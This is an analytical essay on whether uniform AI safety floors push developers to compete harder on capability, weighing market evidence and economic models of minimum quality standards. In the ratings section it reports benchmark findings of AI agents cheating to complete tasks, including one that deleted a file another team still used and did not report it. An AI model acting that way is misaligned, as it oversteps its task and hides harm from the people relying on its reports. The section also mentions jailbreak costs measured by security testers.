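# Do uniform safety floors intensify capability competition among AI developers?

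## What the claim says and how to test it

A safety floor is a minimum safety obligation that applies equally to all AI developers above some size or capability. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each enacted one since 2024. These laws mostly require the largest developers to write, publish and carry out a plan for preventing catastrophic harm. Some people fear that a floor keeps developers from distinguishing themselves by being safer, so they compete harder on how capable their models are and how soon they release them. Others expect a floor to make the race less intense, because no company could get ahead by neglecting safety.

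### The developers and what they compete on

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the current limit of capability. The *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* counted only three major proprietary developers, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but noted that the number at or near the frontier was growing, even though a training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars and companies were sharing less about their methods. In September 2026, five developers (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Because the accord is voluntary, it is not a safety floor.

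These companies compete on capability, speed, price and safety. Capability competition is rivalry over the first two, how able models are and how soon they arrive. Companies gain from speed if there is a first-mover advantage, meaning extra market share or profit for whoever deploys first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, trace that advantage to secret or patented innovations, customers who find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce hardware, data and talent. They also concede that it may be weak in AI, since latecomers can copy the front-runner's research, and that the race may have no finish line. Even without one, companies hurry to stay ahead, especially when the gaps between them are small.

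AI safety is hard to sell because buyers cannot check much of it, even after using the product. Economists call qualities like this credence qualities. Askell and colleagues compare AI safety to the safety of aviation software, which consumers cannot evaluate directly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that customers who cannot evaluate safety may put features and performance first.

Some developers have tried to compete on safety anyway. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described the company's aim as "to make safety something on which AI companies compete" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He calls this a race to the top, in which developers copy one another's safety practices to win staff, customers and trust. The usual example of a copied practice is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which tests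 and safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have one (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026).

### The four links

The claim that a floor intensifies capability competition is really four claims in a row:

1. Safety was a real dimension of rivalry before the rule.
2. The floor narrows the differences in safety between developers.
3. The effort this frees goes into capability, and not into lower prices, profit or safety above the floor.
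4. The gain for capability exceeds any slowdown that the floor causes.

All four links must hold. Someone who gives each link a 70 percent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the whole chain only a 24 percent chance. This is a reason to examine each link separately, though it doesn't refute the claim.

The first thing to test is whether developers competed on safety at all. The most specific testimony that they did concerns hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief, recounts asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. "Almost without fail", those companies then took more interest in the practice. Amodei reports a similar effect from customers only "sometimes". The difference matters because a floor might remove safety as a selling point to customers but not to recruits.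 In *Don't rely on a race to the top*, Adler (2025) accepts that competition produces some safety improvements, but observes that Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic. Competition that takes 17 months to draw a response is fairly weak, so removing it would free little effort for competing on capability.

Next comes the narrowing of differences. Differentiation means offering a product that buyers see as different from rivals' products, which softens price competition. A floor reduces it only under certain conditions, and a toy example brings them out. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, describe an AI product by two numbers, its performance and its safety, and treat a floor as a minimum on the safety number alone. Suppose developer A has a safety score of 8 and developer B a score of 3:

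- With a floor at 2, nothing changes.
- With a floor at 5, B has to improve and the gap shrinks from five points to three.
- With a floor at 8, the gap disappears.

The gap also disappears if the floor is at 5 and A lets its score fall to 5 because the law now treats that as good enough. People who worry about uniform floors have most reason to fear this outcome.

A floor is binding if it makes at least one developer do more than it would have done anyway, and the floor at 2 does not. Real floors may also be non-binding. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, found that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirror what the industry already does. It also found that nearly all the rules it compared make developers publish their safety plans. Publication could work against the claimed effect, because buyers who can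 compare two developers' plans may see more difference between them than before.

Even if the differences do narrow, a binding floor requires more effort from developer B and frees none. Only A could redirect effort, and only if it let its standards slide. B might still look for a new way to stand out, but capability is only one of several options. Differentiation softens price competition, so losing it could instead lead to cheaper models. Moreover, safety rivalry and capability rivalry may not be substitutes. Amodei admits that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as an objection to the whole strategy, because a company that races to the front to pull others up induces them to race on both safety and capability (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).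 If he is right, a floor that pulled others up instead would remove one reason to hold the capability lead, contrary to the prediction that floors intensify capability competition.

The last link depends on whether the shift into capability work outweighs the slowdown a floor causes. Careful development takes testing, research and sometimes a postponed release, and a floor makes everyone do some of it. How much time this takes is disputed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) rejects the belief that safety oversight creates prohibitive friction. Defenders of regulation usually welcome that argument, but it also supports the claim that floors intensify competition, because a floor that slows developers less does less to offset any shift into capability. But a floor so light that nobody notices it probably hasn't narrowed any differences between developers either. The claim therefore seems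 most plausible for a rule that makes developers look equally safe to buyers while taking up little of their time.

### The opposite claim

The opposing argument is that if being first is an advantage, a developer that does safety work its rivals skip loses ground to them. Every developer can see this, so each cuts its safety work a little, even those that would much rather not. The result is a race to the bottom, in which each developer takes more risk than all of them would choose together. Askell and colleagues made this argument in 2019, describing responsible development as a collective action problem, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns of the same race.

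Under a common safety floor, careful developers no longer lose ground by being careful, because their rivals must meet the same requirements. In University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita suggests that firms may support industry-wide rules because common constraints relieve them of the pressure to trade safety for speed. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, blames the race on the lack of such rules. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), he argued that the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. The drug industry offers a rough precedent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes the absence of a race to the bottom among drug makers to strict approval, heavy liability and buyers who prefer proven products.

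This argument also holds only under certain conditions. Cutting corners must actually win developers time or customers today. The floor must rule out the shortcuts that matter and apply to the rivals that matter. The White House adviser David Sacks, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, complained that President Biden hamstrung American companies with his AI order without asking whether China would do the same. Finally, competition must not simply continue in whatever the floor leaves unregulated. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan raises this last problem with the White House accord. He argues that the accord provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so each developer still gains as much as before from going faster.

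Much of the disagreement is about whether being safer helped or hurt a developer competitively before the floor was introduced. If it won customers, a floor takes that advantage away from the safest developer, which will then look for another. If it put the developer behind faster rivals, the floor removes that disadvantage. Both can be true at once, since the same test programme may impress a bank and delay a launch, and the result then depends on which effect is larger.

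### Four meanings of "intensify"

People who agree on all of this can still misunderstand each other, because "intensify" can mean at least four things: faster progress, more money spent on capability, a larger share of resources going to speed, or higher risk.

A hypothetical developer spends $10 billion a year on research, with $9 billion going to capability and $1 billion to safety. A new floor requires it to spend $2 billion on safety and to hold each model back for two months of outside testing. If investors then raise the budget to $12 billion, capability spending rises from $9 billion to $10 billion, but its share of the budget falls from 90 percent to 83 percent. New models may well reach the public later than before, despite the bigger budget. Risk could rise or fall, depending on whether the extra safety work prevents more harm than the extra capability makes possible.

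Gan works through a case with a different pattern. Three developers divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers during a "takeoff", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the baseline, each developer puts 50 percent into capability research and 5 percent into safety research. Gan then raises every developer's safety share to 25 percent, which amounts to a floor.

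| | Safety share 5% | Safety share 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Share for capability research | 50% | 75% |
| Share for customers | 45% | 0% |
| Length of the takeoff | 18 months | about 16 months |
| Probability of catastrophe | 75% | 53.6% |

(The 16-month figure follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.) Progress is faster, and capability research gets more computing power, both in absolute terms and as a share of the total. The floor has intensified the race in three of the four senses, but the probability of catastrophe has fallen by more than 21 percentage points.

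These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan takes the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the developers stop serving customers only because customers earn them nothing in the model. No developer in the model wins business by being safer, so there is no such advantage for a floor to remove. The developers speed up because, once more safety work is done, each month of delay prevents less harm than before. A floor could therefore speed up a race even if the four-link argument failed completely.

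In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that giving each firm in their model more resources always brings the expected arrival of human-level AI forward, but the effect on risk changes sign at a critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can make the outcome safer because firms spend part of the money on safety.

So anyone who says that a floor will intensify competition should say which meaning they have in mind. For a regulator, risk ultimately matters most, but speed deserves separate attention because faster progress leaves less time to find out what a new model can do.

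### The checks, in order

A person judging a proposed floor can work through these questions:

1. **Did safety win business before the rule?** If no customers, recruits or investors chose a developer for its safety, the four-link argument ends here.
2. **What do models of product quality predict?** Economists have long studied the minimum quality standard, their term for a rule that no product may fall below a set quality, and its effects on differentiation and price.
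3. **What happened in other industries?** Some have had one dimension of competition fixed for them, and their rivalry had to go somewhere.
4. **What do race models predict when every developer faces the same floor?** The opposite claim depends heavily on the answer.
5. **What does each legal duty cost a developer?** The answer shows whether the floor binds anyone and how much it slows them.
6. **What do the companies' own frameworks permit?** A competitor clause, a provision letting a developer relax its safeguards because of what a rival has released, would show how a company plans to respond to pressure.
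7. **What have developers done since 2025?** Both claims make predictions about behaviour, and the first state laws on frontier AI date from that year.
8. **Would another tool do better?** The alternatives include a higher floor, rewards for exceeding it, and a pacing measure, which is a rule or agreement that limits how fast capabilities advance, rather than how safe each model must be.

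## Checking whether safety won business before the rule

A floor can remove safety as a selling point only if customers, recruits, investors, insurers or governments were choosing developers for their safety practices before the rule. A safe developer's success doesn't prove that they were. Anthropic has the best safety grades in the industry, but it also sells some of the most capable models, and its success could come from either.

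### What buyers can see

Because disasters are rare, customers can't judge much of AI safety even after using a model (economists call this a credence quality). Suppose one model has a 1-in-100 chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe and another has a 1-in-1,000 chance. Ten years without a catastrophe are about 90 percent likely with the first model and 99 percent likely with the second, so such a record raises the odds that a customer has the safer model by a factor of only about 1.1. Most of the harm would also fall on people who never bought the model, so even a perfectly informed customer would have limited reason to pay to prevent it.

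Buyers can judge other parts of safety better:

| Part of safety | What a buyer can observe |
|---|---|
| Refusals | A lot, but mostly the mistaken ones |
| Reliability | A good deal, after some use |
| Data security | The contract terms, and any breach that becomes public |
| Resistance to jailbreaks (tricks that get past safeguards) | Little, except through outside testers |
| Catastrophic risk | Almost nothing |

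Honest customers rarely ask for help with a weapon, so most of the refusals they meet are errors, and a more cautious model may look worse to them. Artificial Analysis, the testing company that published *Toward a safer future* (2026), designed its rating with this in mind. A model earns points both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first.

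Reliability is the part of safety most likely to win customers. VentureBeat argued that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in spending by businesses because its model, Claude, was more predictable, not because it was smarter. If so, a visible kind of safety did win customers. But a law that makes developers plan against catastrophes would not make their models equally predictable, so Anthropic would keep that advantage.

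### Customers

The best figure supporting the view that safety sells comes from a 2024 survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, quoted in Willison (2024). Of organisations that had switched models, 46 percent gave security and safety as a reason, 44 percent price, 42 percent performance and 41 percent expanded capabilities. Safety came first partly because the survey split capability into two answers, performance and expanded capabilities. Between 42 and 83 percent of organisations gave at least one of these, depending on how many gave both. "Security and safety" is also a broad category, and a company could have chosen it because it worried about leaks of its own data rather than catastrophic risk.

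Later surveys point more clearly to capability. According to Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), Anthropic's share of business spending on direct access to models rose from 40 to 55 percent in a year, while OpenAI's rose from 27 to 31 percent and Google's fell from 21 to 9 percent. Menlo's explanation is that "money follows capability". *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) surveyed executives at 100 large companies, who attributed Anthropic's lead in software development to rapid gains in what its models could do. The two surveys agree even though Menlo has invested in Anthropic and a16z, which published the second, has invested in OpenAI. A third survey, by the research firm ETR, found that Claude's reach among enterprises grew from 21 to 48 percent in a year, and ETR credited much of that growth to coding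 assistants (SaaStr reports the figures).

The executives whom Wang and colleagues surveyed did give data security as a reason for preferring closed models to open ones, whose weights anyone can download. That preference helps Anthropic and OpenAI alike, so it gives buyers little reason to choose one frontier developer over another.

Consumers, at least, can reward a safeguard that makes the news. The closest thing to an experiment came on 27 February 2026, when the Pentagon dropped Anthropic for refusing to loosen its safeguards on military use. The next day, Claude was the most downloaded app in the United States (Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026)). Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that more than a million people a day signed up in the following week.

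Businesses also moved towards Anthropic, but much of that movement came too early for the dispute to explain it. The corporate-card company Ramp tracks which AI developers its business customers pay. In *How did Anthropic do it?*, Ramp economist Ara Kharazian reports that Anthropic gained 4.9 percentage points in February, reaching 24.4 percent of businesses. It also won about 70 percent of its contests with OpenAI for first-time buyers. The Pentagon did not act until near the end of February. In March, the first full month afterwards, Anthropic gained just over 6 points (Ramp, 2026). If Anthropic would otherwise have gained as much in March as in February, the dispute added about one point.

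Kharazian doubts that performance alone explains why demand for Claude kept growing, since OpenAI's coding tool was cheaper and about as good. He suggests that choosing Claude had become a mark of identity. He may well be right, but Anthropic stood out publicly for refusing to drop safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A floor that requires a written plan against catastrophes would not remove that difference between the companies.

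Safety measures can lose customers too. Anthropic had to warn users of its Fable 5 model that it would keep their data for 30 days, and some of them objected. Sizov (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, reports that Kharazian blamed the model's disappointing uptake on its price and on data-retention requirements that regulators had set. Price may have been the main cause. Still, customers can read a data-retention term in a contract, so they are more likely to react to it than to a test for biological risks that they will never see.

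### Recruits and the race to the top

Recruits are better placed than customers to judge safety because many work in the field, can read a technical report critically and have friends inside several companies. Good researchers are also scarce enough that losing a few can worry a rival.

Dario Amodei's argument for a race to the top relies on safety giving a developer a competitive advantage. His main evidence is that rivals became "much more interested" in a practice after recruits who turned them down cited it. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it happens quietly. He also expects rivals to adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and detailed public analyses of risk to improve society's oversight of AI.

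The testimony is specific, but Amodei runs the company that benefits from it. "More interested" may mean anything from a meeting to a new policy, and he doesn't name the practices. However, he also writes in the same essay that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. If that is accurate, being careful has sometimes lost the company more business than it brought in.

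The spread of frontier safety frameworks is a partial test. The evaluation nonprofit METR proposed them in 2023, and the first developer piloted one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have since published one. This looks like a race to the top, although rivalry was not the only pressure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching compliance deadlines in the United States and the European Union.

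Critics reply that the race to the top is too slow, as Meta's 17-month delay suggests, and leaves some developers out. When a model becomes untrustworthy and users complain, its developer may promise a fix the same day, but such pressure does not ensure that nobody acts unsafely. Critics therefore argue that the race also needs a safety floor, because the developers that matter most for safety may respond least to the pressure. This does not contradict Amodei, who also wants legislation.

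The race to the top also raises a problem for the claim that floors intensify capability competition. The race succeeds when rivals copy a practice, which then no longer sets anyone apart. A floor produces the same result by law. If removing that difference pushes developers to compete on capability, a successful race to the top should do so too. Amodei would presumably answer that the leader moves on to a new practice, but a leader can also do that above a floor.

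### Investors and insurers

Investors could reward safety by accepting a lower return from a careful developer or by refusing to fund a careless one. The public evidence is indirect. Menlo, an investor in Anthropic, had good reason to say that a reputation for safety brings in money if it believed so, but it credited capability. When SpaceXAI, which now makes xAI's Grok models, lost market value in November 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) connected the fall to the Democrats' election victory and Elon Musk's ties to the Trump administration. Neither example shows what investors ask about in private, where a serious accident might greatly reduce the price.

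Insurers could also give customers a reason to choose safer models. A hospital that pays a lower premium when it uses a well-tested model has a reason to choose that model, even if its staff can't evaluate the tests. This counts in favour of a particular obligation only if there is a policy whose price or exclusions depend on the practice the obligation requires. A regulator can check by asking insurers for their terms, which is easier than guessing at customers' motives.

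### Governments

In 2026, the US government penalised Anthropic both for safeguards it considered too strict and for safeguards it considered too weak. The company lost its Pentagon contract, and partnerships with defence contractors, because it kept its limits on military use. Then in June, the government restricted Fable 5 three days after its public release because of a jailbreak that affected cybersecurity. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the restrictions ended on 30 June, after Anthropic addressed the problem.

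Eighteen days off the market is a large penalty at the frontier, and it gives every developer a commercial reason to prevent jailbreaks. But avoiding a suspension, unlike meeting a customer's preference for safety, gains a developer sales only while a less careful rival is suspended. If a floor later required all developers to resist the same attacks, each would still want to avoid a suspension, so the floor would not remove this motive for safety.

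### Do ratings move buyers?

Ratings are supposed to reveal hidden quality, and they show large differences between developers. For the Future of Life Institute's index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, from dangerous-capability tests to protection for whistleblowers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, is narrower but more detailed. Its researchers ran the same attacks on one model from each of four developers, then estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of harmful requests in a given field. The table shows both results beside Menlo's figures for business spending.

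| Developer | Index score, out of 4.3 | Cost of a reusable jailbreak | Share of business spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | None found below $14,000 | 55% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | None found below $14,000 | 31% |
| Google | 2.01 | Under $300 | 9% |
| xAI | 0.65 | $58 | At most 5% |

Developers with better grades have more of the market, but this could easily be because they have better models. Changes over time are more informative. Anthropic's grade was C+ in both the winter 2025 edition and July 2026, so a change in its rating cannot explain its 15-point gain in spending. xAI's grade fell from D to F, but its share of businesses rose from less than 2 percent in February to 6.3 percent in October, according to Ramp. In October it grew faster than Anthropic or OpenAI. Kharazian credits its coding product, a popular consumer agent and its large supply of computing power. xAI might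 have grown even faster with a better grade, but the F did not keep buyers away.

One reason may be that the index grades companies rather than the models customers buy. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely a given model performs in use. In tests of how often AI agents cheat to complete a task, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent of scenarios and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8 percent, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. But Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the source of those results, puts another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, at 8 percent, so a single grade for Google can miss a large difference between its models. Customers have a direct interest in this behaviour. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another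 team was still using and did not report it.

The Gray Swan tracker and the Artificial Analysis rating both rate individual models, and Artificial Analysis says it wants to help buyers choose. Both launched in the first days of December 2026, so any effect on sales is still to come. If such ratings catch on, safety could start to win business it did not win before, and a floor set in 2028 might then remove more differentiation than one set today. The ratings will not show buyers everything, since Artificial Analysis limits its first version to requests that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out manipulation, bias and data privacy.

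The Future of Life Institute's grades for governance range from B to F. In existential safety, which covers plans for controlling extremely capable AI, the two best companies have a D+ and six of the nine have an F. So developers differ little on the risks that worry legislators most, and a safety floor could not reduce that difference by much.

### Scoring an obligation

It makes little sense to score "safety" as a whole, because customers may care about one practice and ignore another. A person judging a rule should describe each obligation as narrowly as the law does, then take the channels one at a time:

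- **Plus:** developers gained business, staff or funding by doing more of this than their rivals.
- **Zero:** someone looked for an effect and found none.
- **Minus:** developers lost out by doing it.
- **Blank:** nobody has looked.

Only a plus supports the four-link argument, while a minus supports the opposite claim. The evidence so far suggests marks like these:

| Practice | Customers | Recruits | Governments |
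|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Zero | Weak plus | Blank |
| Resisting known jailbreaks | Zero | Blank | Plus |
| Keeping user data for 30 days | Weak minus | Blank | Blank |
| Refusing some military uses | Plus, mostly consumers | Blank | Minus |

Some of these marks are tentative. The plus for frameworks depends on Amodei's account, and the zero for jailbreaks in the customers column depends mainly on Grok's growth. Investors and insurers have no columns because all their marks would be blank. Only one practice has a plus in the customers column, and a floor against catastrophic risk would probably not cover it.

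The marks should not be added up equally, since some buyers matter far more than others. Kharazian estimates that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses. A regulator could interview a few dozen of those customers and ask which safety practices, if any, changed a purchase. It should also ask for the contracts and tender documents, because almost any company will say it values safety.

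The score can then go into the four-link chain. For a rule that mainly requires developers to publish a framework, 20 percent seems more reasonable for the first link than the earlier illustrative 70 percent. If the other three links stay at 70 percent, the probability of the whole chain falls from 24 percent to about 7 percent.

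## What product-quality models predict when a minimum is set

Suppose some customers do choose a developer for its safety. A floor then forces the less safe developer to improve, and the safer one has to decide how to respond. It could improve too, put less work into safety, or put more into something the floor doesn't cover, such as capability. Economists' models of this decision concern ordinary products and usually have two firms, a leader with the better product and a laggard with the worse one. The firms first choose their products' quality and then compete for customers.

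### How the leader reacts

Economists disagree about how a leader reacts to a minimum quality standard largely because two firms' qualities are strategic complements in some of their models and strategic substitutes in others. Qualities are complements if an improvement by one firm makes the other want to improve too, and substitutes if it makes the other want to lower its quality.

Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, found that the leader improves its product even though it already meets the standard. Once the laggard's product gets better, the two products are more alike, so the firms have to compete harder on price. The leader raises its quality to reduce that pressure, but it can't escape it entirely because the floor rules out the lowest qualities and leaves the firms less room to differ. Customers pay less for the quality they get, and all of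 them gain. Ronnen mentions that this result favours standards for safety products, because their benefits reach people other than the buyer.

If the regulated quality is AI safety, Ronnen's model predicts that the safest developer will do more safety work after a floor is set. In the model, the floor frees no effort for capability work, and the added competition is over price. This assumes that the less safe developer complies. Birg and Voßwinkel, in *Minimum quality standards and non-compliance*, find that if the lower-quality firm ignores the standard, both firms' products get worse.

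Garella (2003), in *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards*, reached the opposite conclusion about the leader by adding differences of taste, such as a preference for a brand or design. Customers' tastes lie evenly along a line with one firm at each end, and a number *t* measures how much customers dislike a product that doesn't suit them. Reaching quality θ costs the leader θ²/2 and the laggard αθ²/2, where α is greater than 1. This is a fixed cost, like research, so it pays off better for a firm with more customers. When the laggard improves, it takes customers from the leader, which then has less reason to invest. If a floor holds the laggard at quality Θ, the leader's best choice is

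(3*t* − Θ) / (9*t* − 1)

With *t* = 1 and α = 2, the firms choose qualities of 0.356 and 0.156 without a floor. A floor of 0.20 raises the laggard's quality by 0.044 and lowers the leader's to (3 − 0.20)/8 = 0.350. The leader then spends about 0.002 less on quality, and the laggard about 0.016 more. If the quality is safety, the floor frees some effort at the leader, as the four-link argument requires, but only about an eighth as much as it adds for the laggard.

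The leader lowers its quality more when customers switch more easily. With *t* = 1/3, the leader's quality is 0.444 and the laggard's is 0.111 without regulation, and a floor of 0.167 lowers the leader's to 0.417. The leader's quality falls by only about half as much as the laggard's rises, but the leader has most of the customers, so the average quality of products sold falls from 0.333 to 0.323 on Garella's formulas. A floor can therefore make the typical customer's product slightly worse, though it makes the worst product better.

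It isn't clear which of these reactions to expect from AI developers. They differ in brand and style, like the firms in Garella's model. There are also more than two of them, and Garella notes that when Scarpa added a third firm to a model like Ronnen's in 1998, qualities could become substitutes for some firms.

Ronnen and Garella both assume that firms set prices. In Valletti's *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (2000), firms instead choose how much to sell, and the price adjusts until customers buy it all. This may suit AI better when computing power is scarce, because a developer can't serve more customers than its chips allow. Valletti found that even a mild floor then reduces total welfare, but that total leaves out harm to third parties, which is the main reason for regulating frontier AI. In *Minimum Quality Standard Under Cournot Competition and Pollution* (2011),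 Lambertini and Tampieri added such a harm to Valletti's model and found that a floor raises welfare if the harm is large enough. With this kind of competition, the leader hardly reacts to the floor. In Lambertini and Tampieri's numerical example, the floor raises the laggard's quality by 10 percent, from 0.0902 to 0.0992, and the leader's by less than 0.2 percent, from 0.2519 to 0.2523.

### Floors that every firm already meets

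A quality floor can reduce the leading firm's research even if every firm already meets it. Garella (2004) shows this in *Are "innocuous" Minimum Quality Standards really innocuous?*, using a model in which the leader can pay for research that makes quality cheaper to produce and the laggard can't. Without a floor, this research lowers the leader's costs and also leads the laggard to lower its quality, which gives the leader more customers. A floor set at the laggard's existing quality prevents this second effect, so the leader does less research.

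The earlier example, with *t* = 1 and α = 2, shows the size of the loss. Suppose a research project would cut the leader's cost of quality by a fifth. Before subtracting the cost of the research, the project would raise the leader's profit by 0.0186 without a floor and by 0.0163 with a floor at 0.156. The floor makes the project worth about 12 percent less to the leader, even though it has not changed either firm's current product.

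Garella calls this a counterexample and draws no general lesson from it, but it is relevant to AI because the state laws that passed mostly mirror what the industry already does. In the model, the leader does less research into the regulated quality. If that quality is safety, the model suggests the leader may do less safety research, but it doesn't predict that the leader will spend the money on capability instead.

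A floor can also affect quality by changing what customers believe. In one version of Garella's 2003 model, customers know the leader's quality but are unsure about a newcomer's, and think it might be very poor. A floor below both firms' actual quality rules that out, so customers expect more of the newcomer. The leader loses some of its advantage and lowers its quality, while the newcomer raises its own. When customers are unsure about both firms, the same floor can raise or lower quality. Of these models, this is the closest to the worry that a law will make all developers look equally safe. The effect requires that customers were avoiding a developer because they feared it was unsafe, and that they trust the law enough to stop.

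A leader may also influence where the floor is set. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (1998) find in *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* that a floor normally raises both firms' quality and total welfare. But if the leader can commit to a quality before the regulator acts, the regulator chooses a weaker floor and welfare is lower. A frontier safety framework published before a law could have this effect if the developer finds it hard to change later. A regulator that treats the best existing framework as the limit of what it can require therefore risks setting a weaker floor than it otherwise would.

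### A model with one visible and one hidden quality

A model with only one quality can't show what happens to capability when the law regulates safety. The model closest to the claim about AI has two qualities and comes from *Minimum Quality Standards and Compulsory Labeling when Environmental Quality is not Observable* (Birg and Voßwinkel, 2017), which was written with household appliances in mind. A customer can tell how well a vacuum cleaner cleans, but not how much energy it uses. The paper calls the visible quality *s* and the hidden quality *v*. It doesn't apply the model to AI, but *s* can be read as capability and *v* as safety.

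A customer who buys a product at price *p* gets a benefit of

θ(*s* + λ*v*) − *p*

Here θ measures how much the customer cares about quality, and λ is 1 if a compulsory label reveals *v* and 0 if there is no label. Customers' values of θ are spread evenly between *b* − 1 and *b*, and each customer buys one product. Each unit costs the firm *s*²/2 + *v*²/2 to make, so every further improvement costs more than the last, and improving one quality doesn't change the cost of improving the other. The moves come in this order:

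1. The government decides whether to set a floor on *v*, require a label, or do both.
2. The two firms choose their *s* and *v*.
3. They set prices, and customers buy.

The table shows the results for *b* = 3, with the leader's figure first in each pair.

| Rule | Visible quality *s* | Hidden quality *v* | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25 and 1.75 | 0 and 0 | 6.03 and 2.28 |
| Floor of 1, no label | 3.25 and 1.75 | 1 and 1 | 6.53 and 2.78 |
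| Label, no floor | 3.25 and 1.75 | 3.25 and 1.75 | 12.06 and 4.56 |
| Label and floor of 2 | 3.30 and 1.80 | 3.30 and 2.00 | 12.18 and 5.10 |

Without a label, customers ignore *v*, so neither firm provides any. A floor then makes both firms provide exactly the minimum. Their costs rise by the same amount, and they pass the full increase on to customers. Customers still compare the two products in the same way, so *s* doesn't change. In AI terms, a floor on safety that customers can't see makes models safer and more expensive but no more capable.

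That result holds only if every customer keeps buying. With a floor of 2 and no label, the laggard's product would cost 4.28, but the least interested customer values it at only 3.50, so some customers would stop buying.

A label on its own doesn't change *s* either. Customers now pay for both qualities, and firms provide as much *v* as *s* because the two are equally valuable and equally expensive. Both firms' profits double, from 0.375 to 0.75, because they can now differ in two ways. Both developers offer some safety voluntarily, and one offers clearly more, which is roughly what people mean when they say safety is a selling point.

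Adding a floor of 2 to the label forces the laggard to raise *v* from 1.75 to 2. Its product becomes more attractive, and the dividing line between the two firms' customers moves from θ = 2.50 to θ = 2.53. The laggard now serves some more demanding customers than before, while the leader has lost its least demanding ones. Both firms therefore aim a little higher, and *s* rises by about 0.05 at each. The leader also raises *v* by about 0.05. (The paper describes the qualities as strategic substitutes at this point, but a leader that improves because its rival improved is a case of complements.)

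In this model, a safety floor can raise capability, but only if customers can see how safe a product is. If they can't, as the evidence on AI buyers suggests for catastrophic risk, the relevant row is the one for a floor without a label. Real laws fall between these two cases because most also require developers to publish their safety plans, which act as a label for anyone who reads and understands them.

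The effect is also small. It raises the leader's capability by 1.5 percent and the laggard's by 2.7 percent. A stricter floor doesn't make it much larger. For *b* = 3, the effect is largest with a floor of about 2.76, which raises the leader's *s* to 3.38, a gain of 4 percent. Floors stricter than that reduce the gain.

The four-link argument also doesn't explain why capability rises here. The leader provides more of both safety and capability, so it isn't taking effort away from safety, and its profit falls from 0.75 to 0.61. The laggard's profit rises slightly, to 0.79. The capability gap between the firms stays at 1.5, while the safety gap narrows from 1.5 to about 1.3. These results count against the third link, that the floor frees effort which then goes into capability, and they show that capability can rise without it. A 70 percent probability for that link is probably too high.

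Small changes to the model can remove the effect. The formula for customers' benefit assumes that customers who care more about capability (*s*) also care more about safety (*v*). If customers instead differ only in how much they value capability, both firms offer the same safety even without a floor. A floor then has no safety difference to narrow, and *s* stays at 3.25 and 1.75.

The direction of the effect also changed between versions of the paper. *Minimum quality standards and compulsory labeling* (Birg and Voßwinkel, 2014) reported that a floor with a label "reduces or enhances" investment in the visible quality, depending on the floor's level. The published version, *Minimum quality standards and compulsory labeling when environmental quality is not observable* (Birg and Voßwinkel, 2018), reports only an increase. Because the result depends this much on the details, it is better evidence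 that a floor with a label can increase this investment than that it will.

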